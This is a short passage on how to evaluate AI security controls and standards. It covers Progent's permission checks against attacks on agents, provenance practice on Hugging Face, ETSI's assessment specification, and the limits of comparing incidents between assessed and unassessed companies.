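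Tests of single controls provide better evidence. For example, the policy checks in Progent sharply reduced the success rate of attacks on agents. This result supports limiting an agent's permissions, but not the other ten controls in the table. Adding up the results of separate tests would also exaggerate the combined benefit, since two controls may stop the same attacks.

In the studies of Hugging Face models, few developers signed their uploads or checked provenance, which gives some reason for doubt. The observations date from before or around the time the baselines appeared, so they show how far practice had to improve but not whether the baselines have changed it.

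ETSI has a companion specification, TS 104 216, for assessing whether a system meets the standard. Assessments could eventually show which requirements companies fail most often. Measuring the effect on security would also require comparing incidents at assessed companies with those at similar unassessed companies. Even that comparison could be biased, because companies that volunteer for an assessment may already have been more careful, and companies that keep better logs may report more attacks because they notice more of them.

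Legal duties could allow a fairer comparison because they also cover companies that would not volunteer. For the stand-alone systems under Article 15, that comparison can't begin before December 2027.
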